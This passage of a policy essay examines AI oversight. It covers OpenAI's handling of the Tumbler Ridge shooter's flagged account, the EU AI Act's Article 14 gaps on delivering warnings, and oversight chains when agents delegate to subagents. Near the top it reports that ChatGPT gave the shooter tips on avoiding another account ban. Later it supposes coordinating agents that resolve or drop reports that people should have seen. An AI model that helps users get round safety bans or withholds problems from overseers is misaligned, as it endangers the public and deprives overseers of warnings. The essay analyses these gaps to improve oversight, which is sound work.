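If the province is right, the automated part of the alert chain worked, but the company did not pass the warning on. OpenAI also seems to have banned the shooter from ChatGPT at some point. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) describes a *Mother Jones* investigation, which found that ChatGPT had given the shooter tips on avoiding "another account ban". A ban can protect a company's service, but it does not warn anyone near the user. It can also make the danger harder to track if the user opens a new account that the company does not connect to the old one.

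There is a serious argument for limiting reports to the police. People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else, and most of those who write about violence will never commit any. Suppose a service flags 100,000 accounts a year and ten of them belong to people planning an attack. If the company reported every account, police would receive 10,000 reports for each real attacker. If its staff reviewed the accounts first, recognised nine of the ten attackers and wrongly reported 1% of the other users, about one report in 112 would concern an attacker. Police could end up visiting novelists or people in distress because of the other reports, and some users might stop asking for help.

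These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a company might report only the clearest threats. That is not a reason for its staff to decide alone, because police may know about earlier threats or access to weapons, which could make an ambiguous message much more alarming. Before reporting a user by name, a company could consult a specialist service that can check such information. It could also lower its threshold for reporting someone who returns after a ban for violent content.

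*Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes the federal government's reaction to the *Mother Jones* investigation, whose author was still waiting for answers from the company. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting. The company is challenging that order, according to a 2026 report by The Canadian Press. The documents could help establish who saw the flag and why the warning went no further.

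### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) sets out the main provisions. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must either build in oversight measures or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out.

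The people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely. As Mitchell and colleagues note, the Act also calls for them to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions even when they are wrong.

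None of these provisions sets a standard for delivering warnings. Article 14 does not require a system to confirm that an alert has arrived, escalate one that nobody acknowledges, or inform anyone when the alert chain breaks. A regulator could reasonably argue that people cannot monitor a system for anomalies if its alerts do not reach them. But a provider could answer that it met the requirement by supplying a dashboard, even if nobody checked it.

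The Act requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. In Gardhouse and colleagues' reading, however, it does not clearly require the deployer to put the provider's oversight measures into practice. A deployer could therefore leave out a second reviewer that the provider had recommended for unanswered requests. The Act also does not class every agent as high-risk, so Article 14 may not apply to the agent in the database example.

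The framework in *KEEPING AN EYE ON AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which is a better test than whether an organisation has appointed an overseer. But the framework treats automated warning systems as an optional aid. Someone who supervises an agent running overnight needs them, unlike a radiologist who reads every scan.

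The high-risk rules are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026). CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. That date applies to areas including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and border control, according to the European Commission. For AI built into products such as lifts or toys, the date is 2 August 2028.

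The delay leaves time to fill the gap. Gardhouse and colleagues expected technical standards for high-risk systems by the end of 2026. The standards could include rules on delivering and acknowledging warnings, like those for hospital alarms.

### Oversight when agents delegate to other agents

The Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, comes closer to dealing with warnings that pass between agents. A companion report on the risks of agents recommends combining several kinds of oversight, such as approval at set points, live monitoring and review of actions in batches. It also suggests relaxing the approval requirements for agents that prove reliable.

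Bengio and colleagues say that when agents delegate to subagents or work across several organisations, whoever runs the orchestration layer (the software that assigns work to the agents and connects them) should maintain "coherent oversight across the chain". This is sensible because the operator can often see both what a subagent reported and what a person received. If no one were given this responsibility, each organisation could check its own part of the chain and assume that another was watching the rest.

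The recommendation does not define coherent oversight, and Bengio and colleagues call governing multiple agents a pressing challenge. An operator could start by numbering each subagent's report and recording what happened to it. Suppose subagents send 500 reports in a week. The coordinating agent resolves 450 and forwards 30 to people, which leaves 20 unaccounted for. Status messages like those in the hospital specifications could then show whether anyone had opened the 30. Someone would still need to read a sample of the 450, because the coordinating agent may have resolved a problem that a person should have handled.

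This becomes harder when a subagent belongs to another company. The operator may receive only a finished report, with no record of what the subagent tried or left out. Bengio and colleagues call for shared conventions on how agents explain their actions to one another and to the people involved. Until companies adopt such conventions, an operator could require its suppliers to pass on original error messages along with any summary.
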